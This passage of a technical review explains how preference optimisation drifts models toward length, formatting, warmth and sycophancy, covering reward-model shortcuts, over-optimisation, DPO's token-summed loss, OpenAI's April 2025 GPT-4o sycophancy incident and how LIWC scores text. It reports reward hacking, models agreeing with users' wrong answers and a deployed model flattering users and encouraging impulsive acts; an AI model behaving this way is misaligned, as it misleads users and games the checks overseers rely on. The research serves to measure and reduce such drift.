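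Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs in which the person picked the answer with more of the trait, $p_e$ is the share expected by chance (0.5), and relevance is the share of pairs in which the two answers differ on the trait. Suppose one answer is wordier in 80% of pairs, and people pick the wordier one in 60% of those. The strength is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

Findeis and colleagues report the same value for verbosity in 10,000 Arena conversations. Structured formatting scored 0.17, factual correctness 0.11 and confidence 0.10, while conciseness scored −0.09. PRISM participants had similar preferences for verbosity, correctness and confidence, but they preferred more polite and less casual language.

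The MultiPref dataset offers the most useful comparison, because different kinds of judges assessed the same 10,000 pairs. Verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgements, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert judgements and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Since the pairs were the same, the difference must come from the judges. The gap between MultiPref and Arena is harder to explain, as the answers in MultiPref may have differed more in length.

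Developers have an incentive to cater to these tastes. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick competed on Arena. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and found the experimental one wordier in almost every pair of responses (strength 0.97). It was also more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted. The comparison doesn't show why the versions differed, but length and formatting are among the traits Arena voters reward most.

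The evidence on friendliness is less consistent. *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction* (Chevi, Inui and colleagues, 2025) related nine features of style to people's choices in three datasets, using only pairs of answers with similar meaning. Friendlier answers had a clear advantage in one of the three. In MultiPref, another of the datasets, judges were instead more likely to choose answers with more complex vocabulary and a less authoritative tone.

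In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) measured tone with VADER, a program that scores text as positive or negative using a list of rated words and a few rules. They applied it to two datasets judged by humans and two judged by GPT-4. Chosen answers were more positive on average than rejected ones in all four datasets, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

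The difference in positivity was too small to predict individual choices well. A rule that picks the more positive answer, and skips pairs that are too close, was right 52.4% of the time in a large set of crowdworkers' choices, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 59.4% of the time in a smaller set judged mostly by graduate students. Picking the longer answer worked equally well in the first set (52.4%) and better in the second (70.0%).

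Hauptvogel and colleagues did not compare answers of equal length. VADER's overall score adds up the scores of individual words before rescaling, so a long answer with many mildly positive words can come out as very positive. Some of the apparent preference for positive words may therefore be a preference for longer answers. The Arena estimates, which adjust for length, fit this explanation. They also don't contradict the PRISM-X results on relationship-seeking, because an answer can be full of positive words without treating the reader as a friend.

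### Is a preference for length a bias?

Calling the preference for longer answers a bias implies that people mistake length for quality. They may instead be right to choose longer answers because those answers tell them more.

Several findings suggest that people mistake length for quality. PRISM participants rated longer answers as more factual and informative, and length predicted that impression better than any other feature Chen and colleagues measured. Arena users prefer the longer of two equally accurate answers. In MultiPref, experts reward verbosity less than non-experts do, as one would expect if people with less knowledge rely more on appearances.

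But each of these findings has another explanation. A longer answer often contains more facts, and then people are right to call it more informative. The accuracy score in the Arena study measures how correct an answer is, not necessarily how much it covers. If someone asks why bread goes stale, an answer that names the cause and one that also explains how to store the loaf could both earn a 10, and many people would have good reason to prefer the second. Experts may reward verbosity less because they already know the background.

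PRISM-X and PRISM also provide direct evidence that people want the content. In PRISM-X, specificity predicted ratings better than any other trait. Adding length to the analysis of the opening choice reduced the estimated effect of specificity by nearly half, because longer answers also tended to be more specific. PRISM participants asked for more detail far more often than for less, and they gave length more weight when their prompts were long or the topic was controversial, where there is usually more to explain. However, longer answers still won more often at equal specificity.

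Which explanation is right probably depends on how long the answers already are. One more sentence can easily add something useful to a 50-word answer, but more text may add nothing to an answer that already runs to a thousand tokens. It added nothing in Li and colleagues' experiments, though their judges were language models. To settle the question for human readers, researchers would need to give people the same information in answers of different lengths, then test what they learned and how long it took. None of these preference studies did so.

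People's preference for longer answers causes a problem in training even if their choices are reasonable. If the more informative answer is usually longer, a model can raise its score by adding information or just by adding words.

### What rewarded warmth can cost

PRISM-X measured how much people liked the answers, but a friendly answer can be wrong. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth makes errors more likely. They rewrote chatbot answers from real conversations to be warmer and tried to keep the content the same. They then used SFT to train five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a warmer style, whatever kind of training produces it.

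The researchers asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised error rates by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest increase on the medical questions (8.6 points). The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France.

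Three further tests make it likely that warmth caused the increase in errors. The warm models gave shorter answers than the originals (734 characters against 877), but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one scored lower on knowledge. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and those models' error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold texts may have differed in other ways too.

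An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), tested two models that were instructed to be warm but not retrained. Their errors also rose, though by less than with retraining and not on every task.

These figures can't be applied directly to preference optimisation. Ibrahim and colleagues set out to make the models warm, whereas the tuned models in PRISM-X scored only about half a point higher on ten-point scales of sycophancy and relationship-seeking. It is not yet known whether a change of that size also causes errors. Researchers could easily test this by giving the models the same factual questions before and after DPO.

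A second possible drawback appears only over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom to versions of Llama 3.1 70B that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. The researchers controlled this by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity at one of five strengths. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

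In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the lead had fallen to 4 points, partly because people had come to like the more distant versions more than they had at first. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, but they reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations with them ended, and a greater wish for future AI companionship. After a month, the relationship-seeking versions had made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health.

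Engagement peaked at a moderate friendliness strength of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (the unmodified model) to 1 (the friendliest version). The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 stood at about 0.28, so a developer who followed users' ratings might still have had reason to make its models friendlier. Most preference data come from single sessions, so they would show the 11-point lead but not its decline over the following weeks.

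## How do reward models and training objectives turn small biases into drift?

The length bias in preference data can be tiny. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured it in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 169,000 pairs of conversations in which people marked the better final reply. The chosen versions averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of about three words. These averages appear to include the earlier turns, which both versions share, so the difference is more informative than the averages themselves.

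Yet after DPO on pairs with a similarly small difference, Park and colleagues' model wrote answers twice as long as those in the data. The bias can grow when a reward model learns from the pairs, when training maximises the reward, or, in DPO, because the loss sums over tokens.

### How a reward model learns a shortcut

To lower its loss, a reward model has to give higher scores to whatever predicts people's choices, including features that merely accompany good answers.

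Suppose the longer answer wins 55% of the time and the reward model has learned no other pattern yet. It minimises its average loss by scoring the longer answer $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.20$ higher, which lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.688. The gain is small, but the pattern is easy to learn because length is much simpler to detect than correctness. Researchers call a feature that stands in for quality in this way a shortcut.

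Tone was even less predictive of which response was chosen in HH-RLHF. Oprea and Bâra found that being chosen had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with polite phrases, so this dataset would give a reward model little training signal to favour warmth in general.

Reward models also differ in the shortcuts they learn. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often several of them scored a correct solution to a grade-school maths problem above an incorrect one. An older model, based on DeBERTa, did so 84% of the time when the correct solution was wordy, but 50% when it was concise. A newer model, Skywork-Qwen-8B, did so more often when the correct solution was concise (85%) than when it was wordy (71%). Training against the newer model might therefore shorten answers to maths problems.

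### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a paper presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, compared reward models with people on five features:

- Length means using more words.
- Structure means using lists in place of prose.
- Jargon means using technical terms that the reader doesn't need.
- Sycophancy means agreeing with the user and echoing their views.
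- Vagueness means making many broad statements in place of a few specific ones.

These features tend to occur together in ordinary answers, so the researchers built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add the feature, and rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that side effects of rewriting would affect both. In their example for jargon, the plain version reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight", while the other uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

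Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. Four reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored the same pairs. All four were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people preferred it in 20.9%. They also scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people preferred it. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Averaged over all five features, they disagreed in 39.4% of pairs.

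Reward models and people agreed much more about lists, which the reward models preferred in 89.5% of pairs and people preferred about as often. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did. But when the researchers asked three commercial language models to judge the pairs directly, the models chose the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

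The result on length seems to conflict with the PRISM and Arena studies, in which people favoured longer answers. This is probably because GPT-4o was instructed to lengthen the answers and change nothing else, so the longer versions contained little new information. This supports the view that people usually choose longer answers for their content.

However, the human verdicts on length were noisy. The reported agreement rate means that all three judges agreed on only about one pair in six, whereas three people tossing coins would agree on one in four. Judges could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity rarer, but some of the disagreement between reward models and people must still come from noise in the human votes.

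To find out where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer in a pair was a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A reward model could have learned both preferences from these data. But reward models agreed closely with people about lists, where the imbalance was larger, and differed widely from them about jargon, where it was smaller. The size of an imbalance in the data is therefore a poor predictor of how far a reward model will depart from human preferences.

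The researchers then tried to repair the reward models by training them further on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. To make each pair, they took a training pair in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

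| Feature | Preference for the version with the feature | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

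Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. But only the improvements for jargon and vagueness were clearly larger than chance. The reward models had not over-rewarded structure or sycophancy to begin with, and the repair may have overcorrected for both. The researchers did not train a language model with the repaired reward models, so they did not test whether the repair would reduce drift.

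### Why maximising a score enlarges its errors

A reward model can be right on average and still mislead, because training favours the highest-scoring answers, which tend to be ones the model overrates. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If we pick the higher-scoring of two answers, its quality will on average be 0.4 above the mean, and its score will overstate that quality by another 0.4. If we pick the highest-scoring of 100, both figures rise to about 1.8.

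Independent errors cancel out across many prompts, but a bias towards length pushes in the same direction every time. The reward model in the earlier example gives longer answers an extra 0.20. The exact solution of the penalised objective weights each answer's SFT probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the extra 0.20 makes a long answer 7.4 times as likely relative to a short one. If the SFT model wrote the long version half the time, the tuned model would write it 88% of the time, although people preferred it only 55% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the tuned model would write it 55% of the time, matching people's preferences.

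The size of a reward model's scores matters as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different tuned models. For example, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. A test that checks only whether a reward model picks the right answer would miss this.

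Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general formula for the change in any feature. In the notation used here for drift, it is

$$\Delta_m = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big(m(y),\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}\right]$$

where $m(y)$ is the amount of the feature in answer $y$ and $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. A feature becomes more common if, among the answers that the reference model already writes, those with more of it tend to earn higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$. It doesn't matter whether people liked the feature itself or something that came with it. If the reference model's answers hardly vary in the feature, there is little to amplify. The formula assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

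Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then generated several new replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and rarer on the others. A reward model that scores corrections higher on most questions can therefore still make a language model more sycophantic on the rest.

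The score can overstate an improvement, but it can also keep rising while quality stalls or declines, which researchers call over-optimisation. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation leads to answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where features that used to accompany quality can dominate the score.

Measuring over-optimisation requires a reliable standard of quality, and human judgements are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of responses, a second reward model learned from those labels, and training maximised the second model's score. The gold score rose and then fell. Since the gold model is itself a reward model, the experiment shows how one score can diverge from another, but not how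 human readers would have judged the text.

### What the penalty does and doesn't prevent

The penalty for diverging from the reference model limits how far training can exploit these errors. With $\beta = 1$ in the earlier example, the share of long answers rose from 50% to 55% instead of 88%. But the penalty depends only on how much the model's probabilities have changed, so it is the same for a change towards padding as for an equally large change towards accuracy.

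The gold-model experiments illustrate this limit. The penalty kept the model closer to the reference model. At any given distance from it, runs with the penalty scored higher on the reward model used in training than runs without it, but their gold scores were not measurably higher.

How much change is safe depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the improvement in true quality in a simplified model of training:

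$$\text{improvement} \le \tau\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true quality across answers, $K$ is the divergence from the reference model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit rises with $K$ until $K$ reaches $\log(1+2pM)$. Beyond that point, the data contain too little information for further improvement, and more optimisation risks exploiting errors. With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, this threshold is 13.3, and doubling the number of comparisons raises it only to 14.0. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in results.

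DPO can over-optimise too, although it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. As the models moved further from it, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the best results often came after training on only a quarter of the data.

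A strong penalty did not stop the models from relying on length. In the same experiments, length explained a larger share of the variation in DPO's implied scores when the model was small or had stayed close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity or little room to change relies more on simple features. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that answers grew most when the penalty was weak, because a strong penalty can reduce the total change while making length a larger share of the change that remains.

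### DPO's implied score is a sum over tokens

DPO also brings length into the loss directly. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is token number $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The same holds for the reference model. Subtracting one sum from the other and multiplying by $\beta$ gives DPO's implied score:

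$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \ell_t = \beta\,|y|\,\bar{\ell}, \qquad \ell_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The log-ratio $\ell_t$ is positive if training has made that token more likely, and $\bar{\ell}$ is its average over the answer.

Suppose the average log-ratio per token is 0.02, which means each token has become about 2% more likely. The log-ratios sum to 2 for a 100-token answer and 4 for a 200-token answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implied scores are 0.2 and 0.4, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the longer answer a 55% chance of being the better one, an advantage that comes only from its extra tokens.

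This can make answers longer, but it doesn't always. If the average log-ratio per token is −0.02, the sum is −2 for a 100-token answer and −4 for a 200-token answer, so the shorter answer has the advantage. Negative values are common in practice because even the chosen answers often become less likely during DPO. An extra sentence raises the sum only if its own tokens have become more likely.

The summed log-ratio usually rises with length on answers that the tuned model writes itself, because the expected log-ratio at each step is then a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. *LaSeR* (2025) shows this tendency in all 32 attempts by a reasoning model at a competition maths problem.

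This does not prove that the model has learned to prefer long answers. Even if training had changed only the wording and left every length unchanged, longer answers would still have higher sums because they would contain more changed words. This may also explain part of the link Park and colleagues found between length and implied scores on the tuned models' own answers.

With a separate reward model, the sum has the opposite effect. The reward is a single number for the whole answer, and the training objective subtracts a penalty of $\beta$ times the summed log-ratio. That sum tends to grow with length, so longer answers usually get a larger penalty. This fits Singhal and colleagues' length-reward runs, in which removing the penalty made answers longer on two of the three datasets.

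### How the lengths within a pair matter

The DPO loss compares two sums, and they usually have different numbers of terms. For a single pair, each update changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-d)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_c|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x,y_{c,<t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_r|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{r,t}\mid x,y_{r,<t})\right]$$

where $d$ is the chosen answer's lead in implied score, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The first sum makes the chosen answer's tokens more likely, and the second makes the rejected answer's tokens less likely.

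If the chosen answer is twice as long as the rejected one, the first sum has twice as many terms. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO therefore learns too much from long chosen answers and too little from short ones. But the factor $\sigma(-d)$ shrinks as the chosen answer's lead grows, which counteracts this effect. The formula alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

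Liu and colleagues offer a different argument. Long answers have very low probabilities, and the DPO loss is most sensitive to the probability of the less likely answer. DPO should therefore mainly make the longer answer more likely when it is chosen and less likely when it is rejected. Making a long rejected answer less likely doesn't teach the model to be brief.

However, this difference in sensitivity appears only in changes to the probabilities. The loss pushes the two answers' log-probabilities equally hard in opposite directions. The conclusion is still plausible because probability taken from a long rejected answer can move to other long answers.

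Lu and colleagues also tuned a 13-billion-parameter SFT model, Tülu 2, separately on two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The chosen answer was the longer one in the first set and the shorter one in the second. On a test of following instructions, the model scored 38% after training on the longer chosen answers and 6% after training on the shorter ones. When the researchers sampled equal numbers of tokens from the two answers in each pair, the score after training on the shorter chosen answers rose to 34%. The unequal sums must therefore have caused most of the gap, although the test measured ability and not length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a recent model, cites the same concern as its reason for using an average instead of the sum.

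The loss and the data don't fully determine how much answers lengthen. When Lu and colleagues trained models with ordinary DPO on the full UltraFeedback set, Tülu 2's answers grew from 262 tokens to 372, while those of Llama 3 8B Instruct went from 421 to 422. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama's length was stable because Meta had already trained it extensively, including on preferences. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the same Llama model's answers grew by about a fifth on the same preference set. Its answers were also almost 100 tokens shorter before this training, which suggests that the two teams generated or counted answers differently. Their training settings may also have differed.

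### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of tone drift in a deployed chatbot is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended this, so the change counts as style drift. On the night of 27 April, OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

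OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

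A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and user feedback 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.4 points. Changing the weights to 60% and 40% puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points, so training favours flattery.

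OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and if those ratings reward flattery in training, they will also reward it in a trial.

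The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. Users also rate single answers with the buttons, not pairs, so this method is closely related to preference optimisation as defined here, but not the same. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

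## How does LIWC turn a text into scores?

LIWC's makers designed it to study people, but it might also help a developer catch a change in tone like the one in GPT-4o. In the 1980s the psychologist James Pennebaker found that people who wrote about emotional upheavals later had better physical health. He had judges rate the essays to learn which features of the writing went with the improvement. Tausczik and Pennebaker recall in *The Psychological Meaning of Words* (2010) that the judges were slow, disagreed even after training, and tended to get depressed when the stories were depressing. Pennebaker and a colleague, Martha Francis, then wrote a program that counted words instead.

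### Counting words by category

The program goes through a text one word at a time and looks up each word in a dictionary, which is a set of word lists, one for each category. An entry can be a whole word or a stem. The stem "happi-", for example, would match "happily", "happier" and "happiness". Each match adds one to the count for that category. At the end, the program divides every count by the total number of words:

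$$\mathrm{score}_c(y) = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[w_i \in D_c]$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in text $y$, $w_i$ is the $i$-th word, and $D_c$ is the word list for category $c$. The bracket equals 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if it isn't. In an example from LIWC's *How It Works*, a 1,000-word speech contains 50 positive emotion words, so it scores 5.0% for that category.

LIWC can count a word in several categories. In Tausczik and Pennebaker's example, "It was a dark and stormy night", "it" counts as a function word (a small grammatical word), a pronoun and an impersonal pronoun. "Was" counts as a verb, an auxiliary verb and a past-tense verb.

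Suppose a chatbot gives the owner of the drooping basil plant this 20-word answer: "Don't worry, your basil isn't dead! Water it today, and I'm sure you will be happily cooking with it soon." The table shows its scores using a small invented dictionary.

| Category | Entries | Matches in the answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | I, I'm, it, you, your | your, it, I'm, you, it | 25% |
| Second person | you, your | your, you | 10% |
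| Auxiliary verbs | be, don't, I'm, isn't, will | don't, isn't, I'm, will, be | 25% |
| Negations | don't, isn't, not | don't, isn't | 10% |
| Positive emotion | glad, happy, happi- | happily | 5% |
| Negative emotion | afraid, sad, worr- | worry | 5% |
| Death | dead, dying | dead | 5% |

Only 12 of the 20 words match any category, but the scores add up to 85% because five words count in two categories. The answer is cheerful and reassuring, yet it scores as high for negative emotion and for death as for positive emotion, because "worry" and "dead" are counted without adjusting for the "don't" and "isn't" before them.

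### Where the word lists come from

LIWC-22, the 2022 version by Ryan Boyd, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Sarah Seraj and Pennebaker, has more than 100 lists. Some categories are grammatical, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and negations. Others cover psychological processes such as emotion, thinking, social behaviour and the drive to achieve or belong. There are also categories for topics and states, including health, culture, perception and focus on the past or present. Many categories form a hierarchy, so every anger word is also a negative emotion word. The list for cognitive processes has over 1,000 entries, while the list for articles has only a few.

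Some LIWC categories, such as articles, require no judgement about which words belong. For subjective categories such as emotion, the developers gathered candidate words from dictionaries, thesauruses, questionnaires and their assistants' suggestions. Three judges then voted on each word, and two votes were enough to add or remove it. A second group of three judges repeated the process and agreed on 93 to 100% of the decisions. These figures apply to the original lists, from 1992 to 1994, which the developers have revised several times since.

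Standard reliability tests don't suit word lists well. Psychologists often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely its items rise and fall together, and they hope for at least 0.6 or 0.7. The articles "a", "an" and "the" had an alpha of only 0.14 across about 2,800 texts of many kinds. Tausczik and Pennebaker argue that this is no reason to reject the category, because the three words clearly serve the same function. People also tend not to repeat themselves, so a writer who has used one word from a list may not need the others.

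Researchers test validity by comparing word use with something they know about the writer from another source. For instance, people who fill in a questionnaire in front of a mirror use "I" and "me" more than people without one, which suggests that these words reflect attention to oneself. Such links are often weak. A meta-analysis cited in *Context is Important in Depressive Language* (Sharma and Sirts, 2024) found that depression had a correlation of 0.19 with first-person pronouns and 0.12 with negative emotion words. A correlation of 0.19 means that pronoun use accounts for less than 4% of the variation in depression.

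### The four summary variables

Besides the percentages, LIWC-22 reports four summary variables, called Analytic, Clout, Authentic and Tone. Each combines several categories. According to the developers' notes on the LIWC website, the program standardises the combined score and turns it into a percentile between 1 and 99, using the normal curve. In symbols,

$$S = 100\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{s}\right)$$

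where $c$ is the text's combined score, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score in a set of comparison texts, and $\Phi$ is the same normal-curve function as in the estimates of users' tastes. A text at the mean scores 50, a text one standard deviation above it scores 84, and a text two above it scores 98. The same change in wording therefore moves an average text by 34 points but a text that already scores 84 by only 14. If a model's answers score in the high nineties before preference optimisation, a large further shift in the same direction will hardly show.

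Analytic has the best-documented formula. Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *When Small Words Foretell Academic Success*, analysed more than 50,000 admissions essays by 25,975 students at a large American university. They calculated the rates of eight kinds of function word and found that the rates varied along one main dimension, which accounted for 35% of the variation. Students who used many articles and prepositions used fewer of the other six kinds. The researchers turned this into a simple sum of percentages, the categorical–dynamic index (CDI):

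$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{CDI} = 30 &+ \text{articles} + \text{prepositions} - \text{personal pronouns} - \text{impersonal pronouns} \\ &- \text{auxiliary verbs} - \text{conjunctions} - \text{adverbs} - \text{negations}\end{aligned}$$

The 30 is there only to keep most scores positive. The average rates in the essays give a typical score of about 16.

Two invented ten-word sentences that make the same diagnosis show how phrasing alone can change the CDI. "The cause of the problem is a lack of water" has three articles, two prepositions and one auxiliary verb, so its CDI is 30 + 30 + 20 − 10 = 70. "It is drooping because you have not been watering it" has two impersonal pronouns, three auxiliary verbs, a conjunction, a personal pronoun and a negation, so its CDI is 30 − 80 = −50. Scores this extreme occur only in very short texts.

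Students with a higher CDI got slightly better grades, with a correlation of 0.20 in the first year and 0.18 in the fourth. Entrance test scores and high school rank explained 21.9% of the variation in first-year grades, and adding the index raised this to 23.0%. The index also varies between texts by the same writer. Each student had written two essays, and rates for the same kind of function word correlated at only 0.28 on average between them.

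Anyone can calculate the CDI, but not the exact Analytic score, because the algorithms for the summary variables are proprietary. The developers refer users to the research articles behind them. Reproducing a score from the CDI would require knowing the mean, the standard deviation and any changes to the formula since 2014.

Clout measures the confidence or social status that a person's language conveys. It is based on five studies of conversation and correspondence. In *Pronoun Use Reflects Standings in Social Hierarchies*, Graesser, Pennebaker and colleagues (2014) found that people of higher rank focused more on others and people of lower rank more on themselves. *The Powerless I*, in The American Scholar, reports that high-status people in these studies used fewer words like "I" and "my" and more words like "you" and "we". The pattern held both when the researchers assigned rank and when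 it arose naturally, as in emails between a student and a professor.

Authentic began as a lie detector. In 2003, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues reported in *Lying Words* on five studies in which 287 students told the truth or lied. In three of the studies, students argued both for their real view on abortion and for the opposite one. In another they described people they liked and disliked, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. In the last, half of them took a dollar from a book, and all of them denied it. Across the studies, five categories helped to separate true statements from false ones:

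$$0.260\,z_{\text{I}} + 0.250\,z_{\text{they}} - 0.217\,z_{\text{negative}} + 0.419\,z_{\text{exclusive}} - 0.259\,z_{\text{motion}}$$

Each $z$ is how many standard deviations a statement's rate is above the average for its study. The categories are first-person singular pronouns, third-person pronouns, negative emotion words, exclusive words such as "but" and "except", and motion verbs such as "walk". A higher total means the statement is more likely to be true.

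This formula classified 61% of the statements correctly. For those about abortion, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 52% for human judges. But Newman and colleagues had fitted the formula to the same statements. For a stricter test, they left out each of the five studies in turn, fitted a formula to the other four and applied it to the one left out. The formulas were right 59%, 59% and 67% of the time in the three abortion studies, but 53% for the descriptions of people and 48% for the theft, no better than chance.

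LIWC's developers have since reinterpreted Authentic as a sign of how little a person monitors their own words. Prepared speeches tend to score low, and relaxed conversations between close friends tend to score high.

Tone combines positive and negative language in one number, and a score below 50 suggests a more negative tone. The developers trace this measure to a 2004 study of how people's language changed around the attacks of 11 September 2001.

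### Objections to word counting

Tausczik and Pennebaker concede that programs like LIWC "ignore context, irony, sarcasm, and idioms". They give the example of "mad", which LIWC counts as an anger word even in "I'm mad about him". They defend the method as probabilistic. Someone who is happy will probably use several positive words and few other anger words, so a single mistake makes little difference. According to LIWC's guidance, scores from a text of 10,000 words are therefore more trustworthy than scores from one of 100, and scores from any text shorter than 25 to 50 words warrant scepticism.

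This defence works if the mistakes are random, but not if they are all in the same direction. Suppose preference optimisation teaches a model to open its answers with "Don't worry". LIWC would then count "worry" as a negative emotion word in thousands of answers, and a larger sample would make the false increase in negative emotion look more certain.

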